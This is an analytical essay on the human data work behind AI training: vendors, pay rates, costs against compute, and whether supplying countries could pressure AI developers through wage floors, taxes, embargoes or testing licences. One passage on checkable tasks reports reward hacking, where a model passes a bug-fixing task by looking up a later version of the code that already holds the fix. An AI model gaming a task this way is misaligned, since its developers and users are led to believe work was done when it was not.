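A newer form of AI feedback uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. A lawyer might list the points a good contract review must cover, and a model then marks any number of answers against the list. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, describes a set of test tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine whose rubrics averaged 29 criteria each. People still wrote most rubrics at the start of 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis of what the laboratories buy. Some companies were trying to have models write the rubrics too, which Kourabi and Patel expected to work better as models improve.

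Some evidence suggests that models cannot supply all the data a developer needs. Sarah Gumpinger, whose company builds a system that gives feedback to trainee professionals, told Cunningham (*Teaching AI to think*, 2026) that AI-written sample answers were too predictable to use. Training on them meant the model was in effect reviewing itself, so she sometimes hires 25 to 50 people to write answers for a single exercise. Her product is very different from a frontier model, though, and she also said the work gets easier as models improve.

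### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests don't need a human rater. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model trained this way, according to Barber and Denain, who studied the market for training tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so buyers want tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may drop a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

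Someone still has to write each problem and the program that marks it. But this takes much less labour per answer than RLHF, where a person has to look at every answer the developer wants ranked. One problem and its marking program can produce 128 marked attempts, and more whenever the developer trains another model on the same problem.

Developers still need people for two reasons. As models improve, their tasks become too easy, and writing harder ones usually takes a more skilled person. Models also engage in reward hacking, which means passing a task without doing the intended work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main concern about quality, and one said that a reliable marking program takes "many many iterations".

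### Tasks that nobody writes

Developers can also generate tasks automatically, which is one kind of synthetic data. Kourabi and Patel describe a public example, SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Software keeps the changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then confirms that at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5 percent of the proposed changes. Another project, SWE-smith, uses a model to put bugs into working code and keeps each bug that breaks at least one test.

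The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel infer from public projects that other frontier developers use similar methods. The human input is the code and tests that programmers wrote years ago for their own purposes. Much of it is already public, so no government can withdraw it.

Synthetic data can also replace the written examples that InstructGPT's contractors supplied. Barber and Denain report that developers save a model's successful attempts at a task and use them as training examples.

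These methods work best for code, because tests can check it. There is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work good.

### Simulated workplaces

Much of that money goes into training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model learns by attempting tasks. An environment might include a copy of a holiday-rental website, a task such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a program that checks the answer. Others imitate a spreadsheet, a customer database or a programmer's computer.

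Building the environments is engineering work, and some of it goes to poorer countries. Kourabi and Patel report that companies hire overseas programmers to copy the look and functions of popular websites, and sell each copy for about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would total several million dollars at that price. An AI developer buys each copy once and reuses it for later models. If a government stopped its engineers from building more, the copies already delivered would not be affected.

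Barber and Denain's study, the best available account of this market, draws on interviews with nine people and written answers from nine more, at companies that build environments, newer AI companies and frontier developers. Several agreed that a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service, can cost about $300,000. The study also cites an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a badly written task can waste more money than it cost. This gives buyers a reason to pay for good work rather than simply take the lowest bid.

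The interviewees were mostly anonymous, and some sell environments, so they benefit if people think environments are scarce. One of them, a founder, said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the difficulty lies in managing them and controlling quality. This remark is more credible because it plays down the scarcity of labour. If the founder is right, the vendor's organisation is harder to replace than any group of workers it hires.

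Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent the money, but it would hardly have considered such a sum if it expected synthetic data to serve the same purpose soon. Anthropic also seems to be trying not to depend on any single supplier. Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to turn environments into a commodity and lower their price, while OpenAI is building its own data team to rely less on vendors.

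### Who the experts are, and what they earn

Mercor, the best-known vendor of expert work, began in 2023 by matching Indian programmers with American start-ups. It now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, so many probably work only an hour or two a day. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million ten months earlier. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of this. Surge AI, an older rival, had revenue of more than $1.2 billion in 2024 and has about a million annotators, according to Contrary Research.

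Pay varies enormously. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the top advertised rates, and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects thousands of others from vendors' job boards. Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer*, an undated advertisement, gives a rate in India for red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The lowest-paid are people in poorer countries whom a researcher interviewed for the ADM+S Centre in Australia. Most of them do general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images.

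| Work | Open to | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Not stated | $400 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance, Surge AI | US residents | $300 an hour (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| All experts, Mercor, October 2025 | 45 or more countries | $85 an hour (average) | Contrary Research |
| Red-teaming, Mercor | US residents | $50 an hour (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Red-teaming in English and Hindi, Mercor | India | $13.87 an hour | Mercor |
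| Law, medicine and finance, Welo Data | Varies | $12 an hour (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| General tasks | Interviewed workers | As little as A$6 a day | ADM+S Centre |

Most of these are advertised rates, and workers may earn much less. OVR News' *Indian Workers Fuel AI Training* (2026), which summarises a Belgian newspaper report, describes a 23-year-old computer science graduate in India who evaluated mathematical answers for Mercor. Mercor had advertised about $100 an hour, but he made roughly $280 a month. The work is also insecure. 凤凰网 interviewed a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. The project stopped two days later, and the writer then learned that it was over.

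The best figures on where these workers live come from Deel, a payroll company, whose 2025 data Cunningham reports. Of more than 70,000 "AI trainers", 58 percent were in the United States, 7.2 percent (about 5,000 people) in India, 4.6 percent (about 3,200) in the Philippines and 1.7 percent (about 1,200) in Kenya. Deel's figures probably miss most of the cheapest work, which often goes through informal channels, so they may overstate the American share. By contrast, Contrary Research lists India as Mercor's largest source of talent and the United States as the second largest, though it is unclear whether this refers to people who applied or to people who got work.

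LIRNEasia's *The shift in AI data work from gig platforms to professional expertise* (2025) contrasts the new market with the older one, in which buyers sent annotation to low-wage countries. India seems better placed than the Philippines to benefit from the change. It has many programmers and science graduates, and vendors already recruit there for expert tasks and may hire its engineers to build environments. But India competes for this work with dozens of other countries, and some jobs are closed to workers there. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* advertises a role open in 16 countries, including Brazil, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, but not in India, Kenya or the Philippines. Only 18 percent of all roles on the site were open worldwide in December 2026, according to its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

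The Philippines has more to lose. Cunningham's example of a Philippine trainer is an annotator earning $15 an hour, and she considers annotation at $15 to $20 an hour the part of the market most exposed to automation. Some Filipino doctors, accountants and engineers will find expert work, but the country's strength was its large supply of English-speaking workers, which is less useful to buyers who want specialists such as tax lawyers.

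The change weakens both countries' leverage, even if India earns more from it. The expert market's largest known workforce is in the United States, where frontier developers can hire without a foreign government's permission. The main vendors are also American, and Chinese developers, which might have been separate customers, are starting to use them. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Mercor plans to open an Asian office to win clients that include Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If this market has hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense, the US government has authority over them.

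### Does human data cost more than computing?

The strongest evidence against treating data workers as a minor input is an estimate in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The paper compares the estimated 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported cost of the computing used to train six leading models of that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. The companies' combined revenue was about 3.1 times the combined computing cost.

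The result depends heavily on which computing costs are counted. Zhu and Kang count only the marginal cost of the final training runs. They acknowledge that this excludes experiments, abandoned runs and data centres, which developers also pay for. If final runs made up a tenth of the computing a developer paid for, the same spending on data would equal 31 percent of computing costs instead of 310 percent.

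The two totals also cover different things. The first is a year of sales to all customers, including some who were not training frontier models, and some of the data went into models released later or never. That total includes the vendors' profits and overheads as well as wages. But it omits developers' own data teams and any vendors the count missed, so it could be too high or too low. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang cite revenue of $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, whereas Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

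Zhu and Kang support the estimate with two smaller cases. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At $100 an example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price. But the $100 is an assumed price for human-made examples, and nobody is known to have paid either total. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 an example, the data would cost more than the computing in both cases. If the examples were generated automatically, the data might cost less than the computing.

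Barber and Denain seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that developers spend far more on computing than on environments. They compare Anthropic's possible $1 billion in spending on environments with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Both comparisons can be right, because the earlier one counts only final training runs, while theirs counts all the computing that goes into research. Theirs is more useful for judging how much a developer would notice a rise in the price of data.

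Zhu and Kang are still right that developers need human data. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on it, despite a strong incentive to replace it with something cheaper. They would be unlikely to do this if AI feedback and synthetic tasks were good enough on their own.

### Needing people without needing one country's people

Human data can therefore be essential and expensive even if the workers in any single country are low-paid and replaceable. A developer that lost its contributors in the Philippines would mostly have to find others, though losing all its human contributors would put it in serious trouble.

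InstructGPT provides a small test of how well one group of raters can replace another. OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. In another experiment, OpenAI divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out. These results suggest that a developer who changes raters can keep most of what it has learned from the old ones. They do not show that raters from different cultures are interchangeable, because the groups came from the same vendors and worked mostly in English.

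The most likely exception is work in a country's own languages, though machine translation weakens that advantage. Kourabi and Patel note that contractors can write solutions in any language and a model can then translate them. Translation is good enough for a physics problem, but not for judging whether a model's Hindi sounds natural or whether a joke would offend people in Lucknow. Deel reports that developers often need native speakers for such checks.

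Mercor's red-teaming job in India required native-level Hindi as well as English. It paid $13.87 an hour, a little over a quarter of what the company typically advertises for red-teaming in the United States. If people with those skills were hard to find, Mercor would probably have had to offer more.

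## What would a wage floor, a tax or an embargo on data work cost a developer?

Data work is so cheap in the supplying countries that a government could triple the lowest pay and the work would still cost less than in the United States. Abungu, Malonza and Adan, in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome*, suggest using this gap to make dangerous AI harder to build. Supplying countries could raise the minimum wage for data labelling, make vendors provide more psychological support, and tax the vendors more heavily. RLHF would then cost more, which they expect to "raise barriers to building highly capable AI". They use "highly capable AI" for systems that outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, can make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness.

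The argument assumes developers do not want to release severely misaligned models, which pursue goals people did not intend. A developer that relies on RLHF to prevent misalignment cannot simply skip it when the price rises. Abungu and colleagues also think RLHF could add to the danger, because its success so far helps companies argue their models are safe enough and gives them the confidence to build more capable ones. A higher price might then slow developers down even if RLHF could never make a highly capable system safe.

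They acknowledge several weaknesses. Leading developers may be rich enough to pay the higher price, in which case the proposals "may appear anodyne at best", and the paper does not estimate the amounts. They also note that newer methods may displace RLHF, but they expected people to keep a major role in whatever came next, which has largely happened. A poor country also has little reason to tax a growing industry, so they suggest that donors could make the tax a condition of aid or loans. A donor would have to want frontier AI to cost more, and keep paying for as long as the tax lasted. The US government is unlikely to do this, since most of the companies that would pay the tax are American.

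### An illustrative bill

As an invented example, suppose a developer uses 10,000 workers in one country for 2,000 hours a year each and pays them $2 an hour. *Securing US AI Supply Chains* (Sajjad, 2025) gives that rate as the top of the range for Kenyan annotators at Sama in 2022 and 2023. The developer pays $40 million a year for 20 million hours of work. If the government sets a wage floor of $6 an hour and the developer stays, the bill rises by $80 million a year. If workers in another country will do the same job for $3 an hour, moving there adds only $20 million a year, plus the cost of any delay.

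OpenAI's costs totaled about $34 billion in 2025, including $19.18 billion for research and development, according to the audited accounts that Zitron (2026) describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. An extra $80 million would be 0.24 percent of that total, or about 21 hours of spending, and an extra $20 million would be about five hours. Developers' budgets have kept growing since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

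The worry that rich developers would absorb the cost looks justified. OpenAI loses money, which might make it more careful about small costs, but the wage floor would have increased its 2025 loss by 1 percent. That loss was about $8 billion without non-cash items, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*. Investors have covered far bigger sums, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

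The result changes only if the number of hours is far larger. An extra $4 an hour would equal 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 costs at 85 million hours, which is full-time work for 42,500 people. Reaching 10 percent would take 425,000 people, roughly the number of annotators Aggarwal estimated worldwide in 2024.

Raising the floor further would add a limited amount to a developer's costs. Sajjad puts American pay for similar tasks at $15 to $30 an hour, so with a floor above $15 the developer could save money by hiring some Americans instead. On 20 million hours, that limits the increase to about $260 million a year, or 0.8 percent of OpenAI's costs. A $6 floor would also not affect expert work, since even Mercor's red-teaming job in India already pays more than twice that.

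Vendors could not absorb much of the increase. Mercor passes on roughly two thirds of its revenue to workers. If a vendor with that split had to triple workers' pay, the remaining third would cover only a quarter of the increase, even if the vendor had no other costs. It would have to charge its clients more or lose the business.

### When the developer would stay

Delay can cost a developer more than higher wages. The table shows the developer's extra costs in millions of dollars, assuming that each week of delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier example of a delayed release. The starting case is 20 million hours of data work a year, a $6 hourly wage floor and a $3 hourly wage in the other country.

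| Case | Stay, one year | Move, one year | Stay, three years | Move, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 80 | 20 | 240 | 60 |
| One-week delay | 80 | 70 | 240 | 110 |
| Two-week delay | 80 | 120 | 240 | 160 |
| Five-week delay | 80 | 270 | 240 | 310 |
| $3.50 floor, one-week delay | 30 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| $5.50 wage elsewhere, one-week delay | 80 | 120 | 240 | 260 |
| 100 million hours, two-week delay | 400 | 200 | 1,200 | 400 |

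With a two-week delay, a developer that needs the workers for only a year would stay, but one that needs them for three years would move. The second developer would stay if the floor were no higher than about $4.67, which would cost it $53 million a year. A government could therefore more than double its workers' pay without losing the work. If a week of delay cost $500 million, one week would cost more than three years of the $6 floor, so the developer would stay.

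The last row may make moving look better than it is, because 50,000 workers would probably take longer to replace than 10,000. But a wage law usually takes months to pass, and the developer can train a second team in that time, so the move may cause no delay when the floor takes effect.

An embargo forces the developer to move even if staying would be cheaper, so it always costs the developer at least as much as a floor would. With a five-week delay, the first year costs $270 million instead of $80 million. That is still only 0.8 percent of OpenAI's 2025 spending. The workers lose all $40 million of their wages, minus whatever they can earn elsewhere.

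A tax of $4 an hour would cost a developer that stays $80 million, the same as the wage floor, but the money would go to the government. If the developer refused to pay more, the vendor might try to take some of the tax out of wages. SOMO found that vendors depend heavily on their largest clients, which makes this a serious risk, though a minimum wage would limit it.

Psychological support would cost much less. One counsellor for every 50 workers, at an assumed $20,000 a year, comes to $4 million, or 20 cents per hour worked. That would hardly stop a developer from building a frontier model, but there is a strong case for requiring the support anyway, because Sajjad reports that workers at Sama had to review up to 700 passages and clips a day, many of them graphic.

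### Would resentment lead to an embargo?

Sajjad thinks countries that supply data workers could cut developers off in anger, without any plan to influence them. In a paper for the John Quincy Adams Society, an American network that favours a restrained foreign policy, she argues that low pay, traumatic material and secretive subcontracting are turning Kenya, India and the Philippines against American companies. She expects their governments to respond with "data embargoes" that would "cripple American AI training pipelines" and leave Chinese competitors with better access to workers and data.

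She has good evidence that workers are angry. More than 185 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama, and nearly 100 Kenyan tech workers wrote to President Biden about abuse by American companies. Her evidence that governments are moving towards an embargo is weaker, because it consists mainly of two claims about the law.

The first concerns Kenya's National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030, which she describes as "mandating local processing for AI projects". But a strategy is a policy document and cannot by itself stop a company from exporting a dataset. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by an international law firm, lists the strategy under policy and says Kenya has no regulatory oversight of AI. The binding rules are in the Data Protection Act of 2019, which allows a company to send personal data abroad if it can show that adequate safeguards are in place, or on other grounds,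 such as when the transfer is necessary for a contract. The Act also lets the responsible minister require certain kinds of processing to be done on servers in Kenya, to protect the state's strategic interests or revenue. Kenya could use this power to restrict exports of some data, but it is not a general ban.

Kenya's Senate is considering a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence Bill. It had its first reading in April 2026 and would set up an AI commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The bill does not look like the start of an embargo, since analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* complain that it leaves gaps on data sovereignty.

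Sajjad says that 2025 amendments to India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act are "effectively creating embargoes" for secretive American subcontractors, but the Act allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted. The 2025 changes were also rules issued under the 2023 Act, not amendments to it. The rules do let the government require companies that it designates as significant data holders to keep specified data in India. But the Act exempts Indian firms from most of its duties, including the limits on transfers, when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client. This exemption covers a lot of outsourced data work and suggests that India wanted to protect the industry.

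Both countries' laws also cover personal data rather than the work itself, which a labour embargo would have to cover. In most data work, the developer sends images or model answers, and the workers return labels and ratings. A judgement that one explanation of photosynthesis is clearer than another contains no personal data about a Kenyan or Indian citizen. Data laws could affect projects that collect workers' voices, faces or identity documents, but most rating could continue.

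It is also unclear whether workers would be better off with Chinese clients. Sajjad says Chinese firms offer steadier jobs, but the research she cites is about annotation in China, and the middlemen who recruit for Chinese companies in Kenya offer no written contracts.

Sajjad proposes that the US government require annual audits of the AI supply chains of companies with revenue above $1 billion, and tie its export licences to living wages and mental-health care. These measures might help workers, but they rely on the US government's power over its own companies rather than on Kenya or India having leverage.

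### A price gives the developer nothing to comply with

A $6 wage floor in Kenya would cost a developer the same whether it let outside testers examine all of its models or none, so it could not lower its bill by becoming safer. A higher price for data work could reduce risk only by making developers train fewer or less capable models, and the sums above are too small for that.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Abungu and colleagues suggest that a country such as India should let developers use its government-funded supercomputers only if they report large training runs and pause when a model shows significant capabilities and misalignment. A developer that wants to use the supercomputers then knows what it has to do. The paper's proposals for data work don't make access depend on a developer's conduct in this way.

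A higher price for data work might make models less safe. Abungu and colleagues call RLHF "arguably the best discovered way to 'align' models", and Sama's Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI so that its models would produce less biased and harmful output. A tax on data work would fall partly on this kind of safety work. Much of the training that makes models better at coding and mathematics would largely escape the tax, because it uses answers that a computer can check.

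The effect depends on how a developer sets its budgets. Suppose a safety team has $40 million for ratings. At $2 an hour it can buy 20 million hours, but at $6 it can buy only about 6.7 million. A company with OpenAI's resources could easily increase the team's budget, or the team could replace some of the ratings with AI feedback. But managers may be readier to cut ratings of rare but dangerous answers than ratings that make products pleasant to use, because the latter bring in more revenue. There is no public evidence that a developer has made such a cut because of wages, but it is a plausible risk and would work against the policy's purpose.

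Licensing vendors to work only for developers that accept testing by an approved outside body would create a clearer incentive. Wages would stay the same, so the country would lose no work if the developer complied. The developer would compare the cost of testing with the cost of moving, which is $120 million in the first year if moving takes two weeks. It would probably accept tests that cost $10 million and ran alongside its own checks, but it would move if the tests delayed the release by four weeks, at a cost of $200 million.

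The licence could therefore require only modest changes, and some developers already accept these. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. A licence that required evaluators would change little at Anthropic, and one that required it to slow down would probably fail. A requirement for evaluators could make the most difference to a developer that doesn't strongly object to outside testing but has never had a reason to arrange it.

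A government could also tax data work at $4 an hour and waive the tax on work done for developers that pass the test. In the example, the waiver would save a developer $80 million a year if it stayed, though it is worth less to a developer that can move cheaply. A waiver is less risky for the country than a ban, because a developer that refuses the test can keep its workers and pay the tax. But both the waiver and the licence require the government to know whose models the workers are training.

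### Following the work through the vendors

The testing body can confirm which developers have let it in. Finding out which developer is buying a particular piece of work is much harder, because vendors keep their clients secret. But vendors presumably have detailed records of the work itself. Mercor, for example, required the writer 凤凰网 interviewed to install monitoring software on her computer. A government could require vendors to keep such records and show them to inspectors.

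No government seems to have tried a licence of this kind, but it could work roughly as follows:

1. Each vendor enters its clients and projects in a confidential state register, and the law overrides any secrecy agreement that would prevent this.
2. The register gives each project a number, which the vendor passes on to its subcontractors. Workers see the number with their tasks and can check that the project has a licence without learning the client's name.
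3. The developer gives the register its own list of vendors and the hours it bought from each. The regulator compares the two lists, much as a tax authority matches a seller's invoices with a buyer's.
4. Inspectors make unannounced visits and compare payrolls and bank transfers with the hours on the register.

Sajjad proposes similar inspections for her labour audits. She cites the precedent of cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where she says audits reduced the worst forms of child labour at the sites they covered. She also cites the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, under which American customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A supplying country could likewise presume that any project without a number is unlicensed and require the vendor to prove who its client was.

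Work could still reach a developer that had refused testing. Barber and Denain found that companies sell some training tasks to several developers and charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights. A vendor could produce a task for a licensed client and later sell a copy to an unlicensed one. The government could ban resale, but then clients might have to pay the exclusive price. A foreign vendor could also mix Kenyan ratings with ratings from ten other countries before delivering them. Only the developer would know all its suppliers, and Kenyan inspectors have no right to search offices in the United States.

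A government might want to exempt safety work from the licence, for the reasons above, but that would be even harder. Companies that build training environments told Barber and Denain that they do not always know how customers use those environments. A vendor could not honestly certify that its ratings would be used only for safety training.

Courts can sometimes treat a vendor's client as the workers' employer. Sajjad reports that in 2023 a Kenyan court called Meta the "true employer" of content moderators who worked for Sama, but by then Meta had ended its contract with Sama. A licence would also be hard to enforce against informal recruiters on WhatsApp and people who work through rented foreign accounts.

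Kenya might learn more by checking the AI products that companies sell there. The AI Bill would require companies to keep records of the training datasets for high-risk systems for at least five years, according to EY (2026). The law firm Bowmans says the Bill would apply to any business operating AI systems in Kenya, including multinationals. If the commissioner required those records to show who had labelled the data, developers would have to account for their whole supply chain. This would work only with developers that wanted to keep their Kenyan customers, whether or not they needed Kenyan workers.

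## Could a home country withhold its researchers and engineers?

An American developer would have far more trouble replacing its immigrant researchers than its data workers. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, report that Meta hired 11 leading scientists for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all of them immigrants, mostly from India or China. Nearly all had earned their doctorates at American universities, so they had left home years before Meta recruited them. To withhold them, their home governments would have had to stop them from leaving as students, before anyone knew which of them would become leading scientists.

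### How much developers depend on foreign researchers

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 ranks India second for AI authors and inventors, with 50,460 in 2025, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026). The United States had 220,520 and Germany 48,520. The ranking omits China because the data come from Zeki, a company that tracks researchers in every country except China. The count presumably includes anyone with a relevant paper or patent, and only a small fraction of these people could lead work on a frontier model.

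India also had the largest net outflow of AI talent that year, at −16.9, against −7.1 for Canada and −2.4 for Germany. ThePrint gives no unit for these numbers, so readers can rank the countries but can't tell how many people left. The AI Index still describes India as changing from exporting talent to absorbing it, mainly because so few researchers now move to the United States. If that continues, the Indian government will have more researchers within its jurisdiction, but American developers will depend less on new arrivals from India.

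Top Chinese AI researchers working in the United States have mostly stayed there despite years of political tension. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions, drawn from a sample of 675 with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true rate of staying could plausibly be between 79 and 92 percent. The study follows people who were already successful in 2019, so it cannot measure how many younger researchers now choose not to leave China. Only 41 of the 87 worked for companies, and most of the others were professors.

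Fry and Glennon's study, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, has the most information about employers. It covers 1,757 people who completed AI doctorates at twenty top American universities between 2014 and 2018. About 20 percent had earned their first degree in China and 8 percent in India.

| Country of first degree | Graduates | First job in industry | First job at a top AI employer |
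|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 839 | 51% | 26% |
| Low- and middle-income Asian countries (96% China or India) | 522 | 70% | 51% |
| Other countries | 396 | 58% | 38% |

At these rates, immigrants made up about half the graduates but took roughly two thirds of the jobs at top AI employers. Fry and Glennon's list of top employers, drawn partly from rankings of the time, includes Google, Facebook and Microsoft, but also Disney and Wells Fargo. OpenAI is not on it, and Anthropic did not yet exist. The figures therefore describe the large technology companies of the late 2010s better than today's frontier developers, though the hiring at Meta suggests the pattern has lasted.

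Both studies infer a person's origin from the country of their first degree, which misses people who emigrated as children or for college. Fry and Glennon surveyed some of their graduates and found that this method had correctly identified 81 percent of the immigrants. Judged by first degree, India accounts for 11 percent of the American-based researchers in the NeurIPS sample and China for 27 percent. Losing a tenth of its researchers at once, let alone a quarter, would seriously delay any developer, but neither government could order these researchers home.

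### Emigrants are mostly out of reach

More than 90 percent of the graduates in every group stayed in the United States after their doctorates. American immigration law encourages them to arrive as students. The H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, is limited to 85,000 a year and allocated by lottery, in which about 42 percent of applicants succeeded for the 2022 fiscal year. Student visas have no annual limit, and a science or engineering graduate can work for up to three years before needing another visa, which gives an employer several chances to enter them in the lottery.

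This route delays the effect of any exit control. A doctorate takes about five or six years, so a ban on new students leaving India in 2027 would reduce the number of Indian graduates available to developers in about 2032. A ban on experienced researchers leaving would take effect sooner but involve few people. Suppose a developer hires 200 researchers a year and 11 percent of them, or 22, are Indian. If a quarter of those came directly from India, the developer would lose five or six recruits in the first year and keep all its existing staff.

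Emigrants can also change nationality. India and China do not allow dual citizenship, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen loses their original citizenship, and the home government loses most of its legal authority over them. Indians often wait much longer than others for permanent residence, because American law limits the share granted each year to people born in any one country. Until they naturalise, they need a valid Indian passport to travel and to keep their immigration documents valid.

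India could in theory refuse to renew the passports of people who work for a developer that rejects outside testing. This may be its strongest measure against researchers who have already left, but it would punish Indian citizens for their employer's policy. It would also give them a strong reason to seek another nationality, and the US government could respond by giving them permanent residence. The plan would probably fail in an Indian court. In *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court treated foreign travel as part of personal liberty and held that the government could take a passport away only by a fair and reasonable procedure.

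International law protects the right to leave more directly. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. India, Kenya and the Philippines are all parties to the treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the treaty, concluded in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. By that standard, a government could hardly justify keeping computer scientists at home to put pressure on a foreign AI company.

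A government might reply that frontier AI threatens the safety of its whole population, which would bring the ban within the exceptions. That argument has some weight, since a government does not have to wait for a disaster before it protects the public. But the restriction must also be proportionate and likely to work, and keeping five or six recruits from a developer would do very little to reduce the danger. No police force enforces Article 12, however, and several governments have barred nurses and domestic workers from going abroad. An engineer with a university degree and a foreign job offer is more likely than a domestic worker to have the money and connections to challenge a ban.

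### Taxing people who have left

A government that cannot bring its emigrants back might still tax them. Jagdish Bhagwati, an Indian-born economist, proposed this in the early 1970s as compensation for countries that had paid to educate doctors, engineers and scientists and then lost them. In an early version, skilled emigrants from poor countries would pay a surtax of around 10 percent on their incomes for their first ten years abroad. Rich countries would collect it, and the United Nations would spend the money on development.

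The proposal depended on rich countries to collect the tax because a home government cannot easily do so itself. It doesn't know what an emigrant earns abroad and cannot deduct the tax from a foreign salary. The host government can do both, but collecting the tax would make its country less attractive to the immigrants it wants, and the revenue would go to another country. In the United States, an extra tax on immigrants from particular countries might also violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

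Bhagwati later favoured letting countries tax their citizens wherever they live, as the United States does. The Philippines had such a tax, at rates of 1 to 3 percent, until the late 1990s, but it relied heavily on what emigrants chose to declare. Eritrea collects a 2 percent tax from its citizens abroad by refusing them official documents if they don't pay. This threat works best on people who need the documents, and a researcher with an American passport usually doesn't.

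Even if India managed to collect 10 percent from a researcher who earned $1 million a year, the developer could raise the researcher's salary to cover the $100,000 tax. Fry and Glennon compare the pay of leading AI scientists with that of elite athletes, so a developer would probably regard the extra cost as minor. Like a wage floor for data workers, the tax would also cost the developer the same whether or not it became safer.

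India could fix that defect by waiving the tax for people whose employers accept outside testing. Each Indian researcher would then have a financial reason to argue for testing inside the company, where staff have more influence than a foreign ministry does. This use of Bhagwati's idea would still require a tax that India can collect, and it could backfire if researchers resented the tax more than they cared about the testing.

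### Engineers who stay in India

The Indian government has far more authority over people who work for foreign companies from inside India. NASSCOM and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of these companies' engineering and business centres there in 2024, with about 1.9 million employees and $64.6 billion in annual revenue. The government could make a centre's licence depend on the parent company's conduct without restricting any employee's right to travel.

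But frontier research is probably a very small part of these centres' work. Their staff write banking software, design chips, run payrolls and maintain corporate networks. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Bengaluru since 2005, and Google opened one there in 2019. Some of their researchers work on language models, especially for Indian languages. OpenAI and Anthropic announced Indian offices in 2025, mainly to serve a large and growing market.

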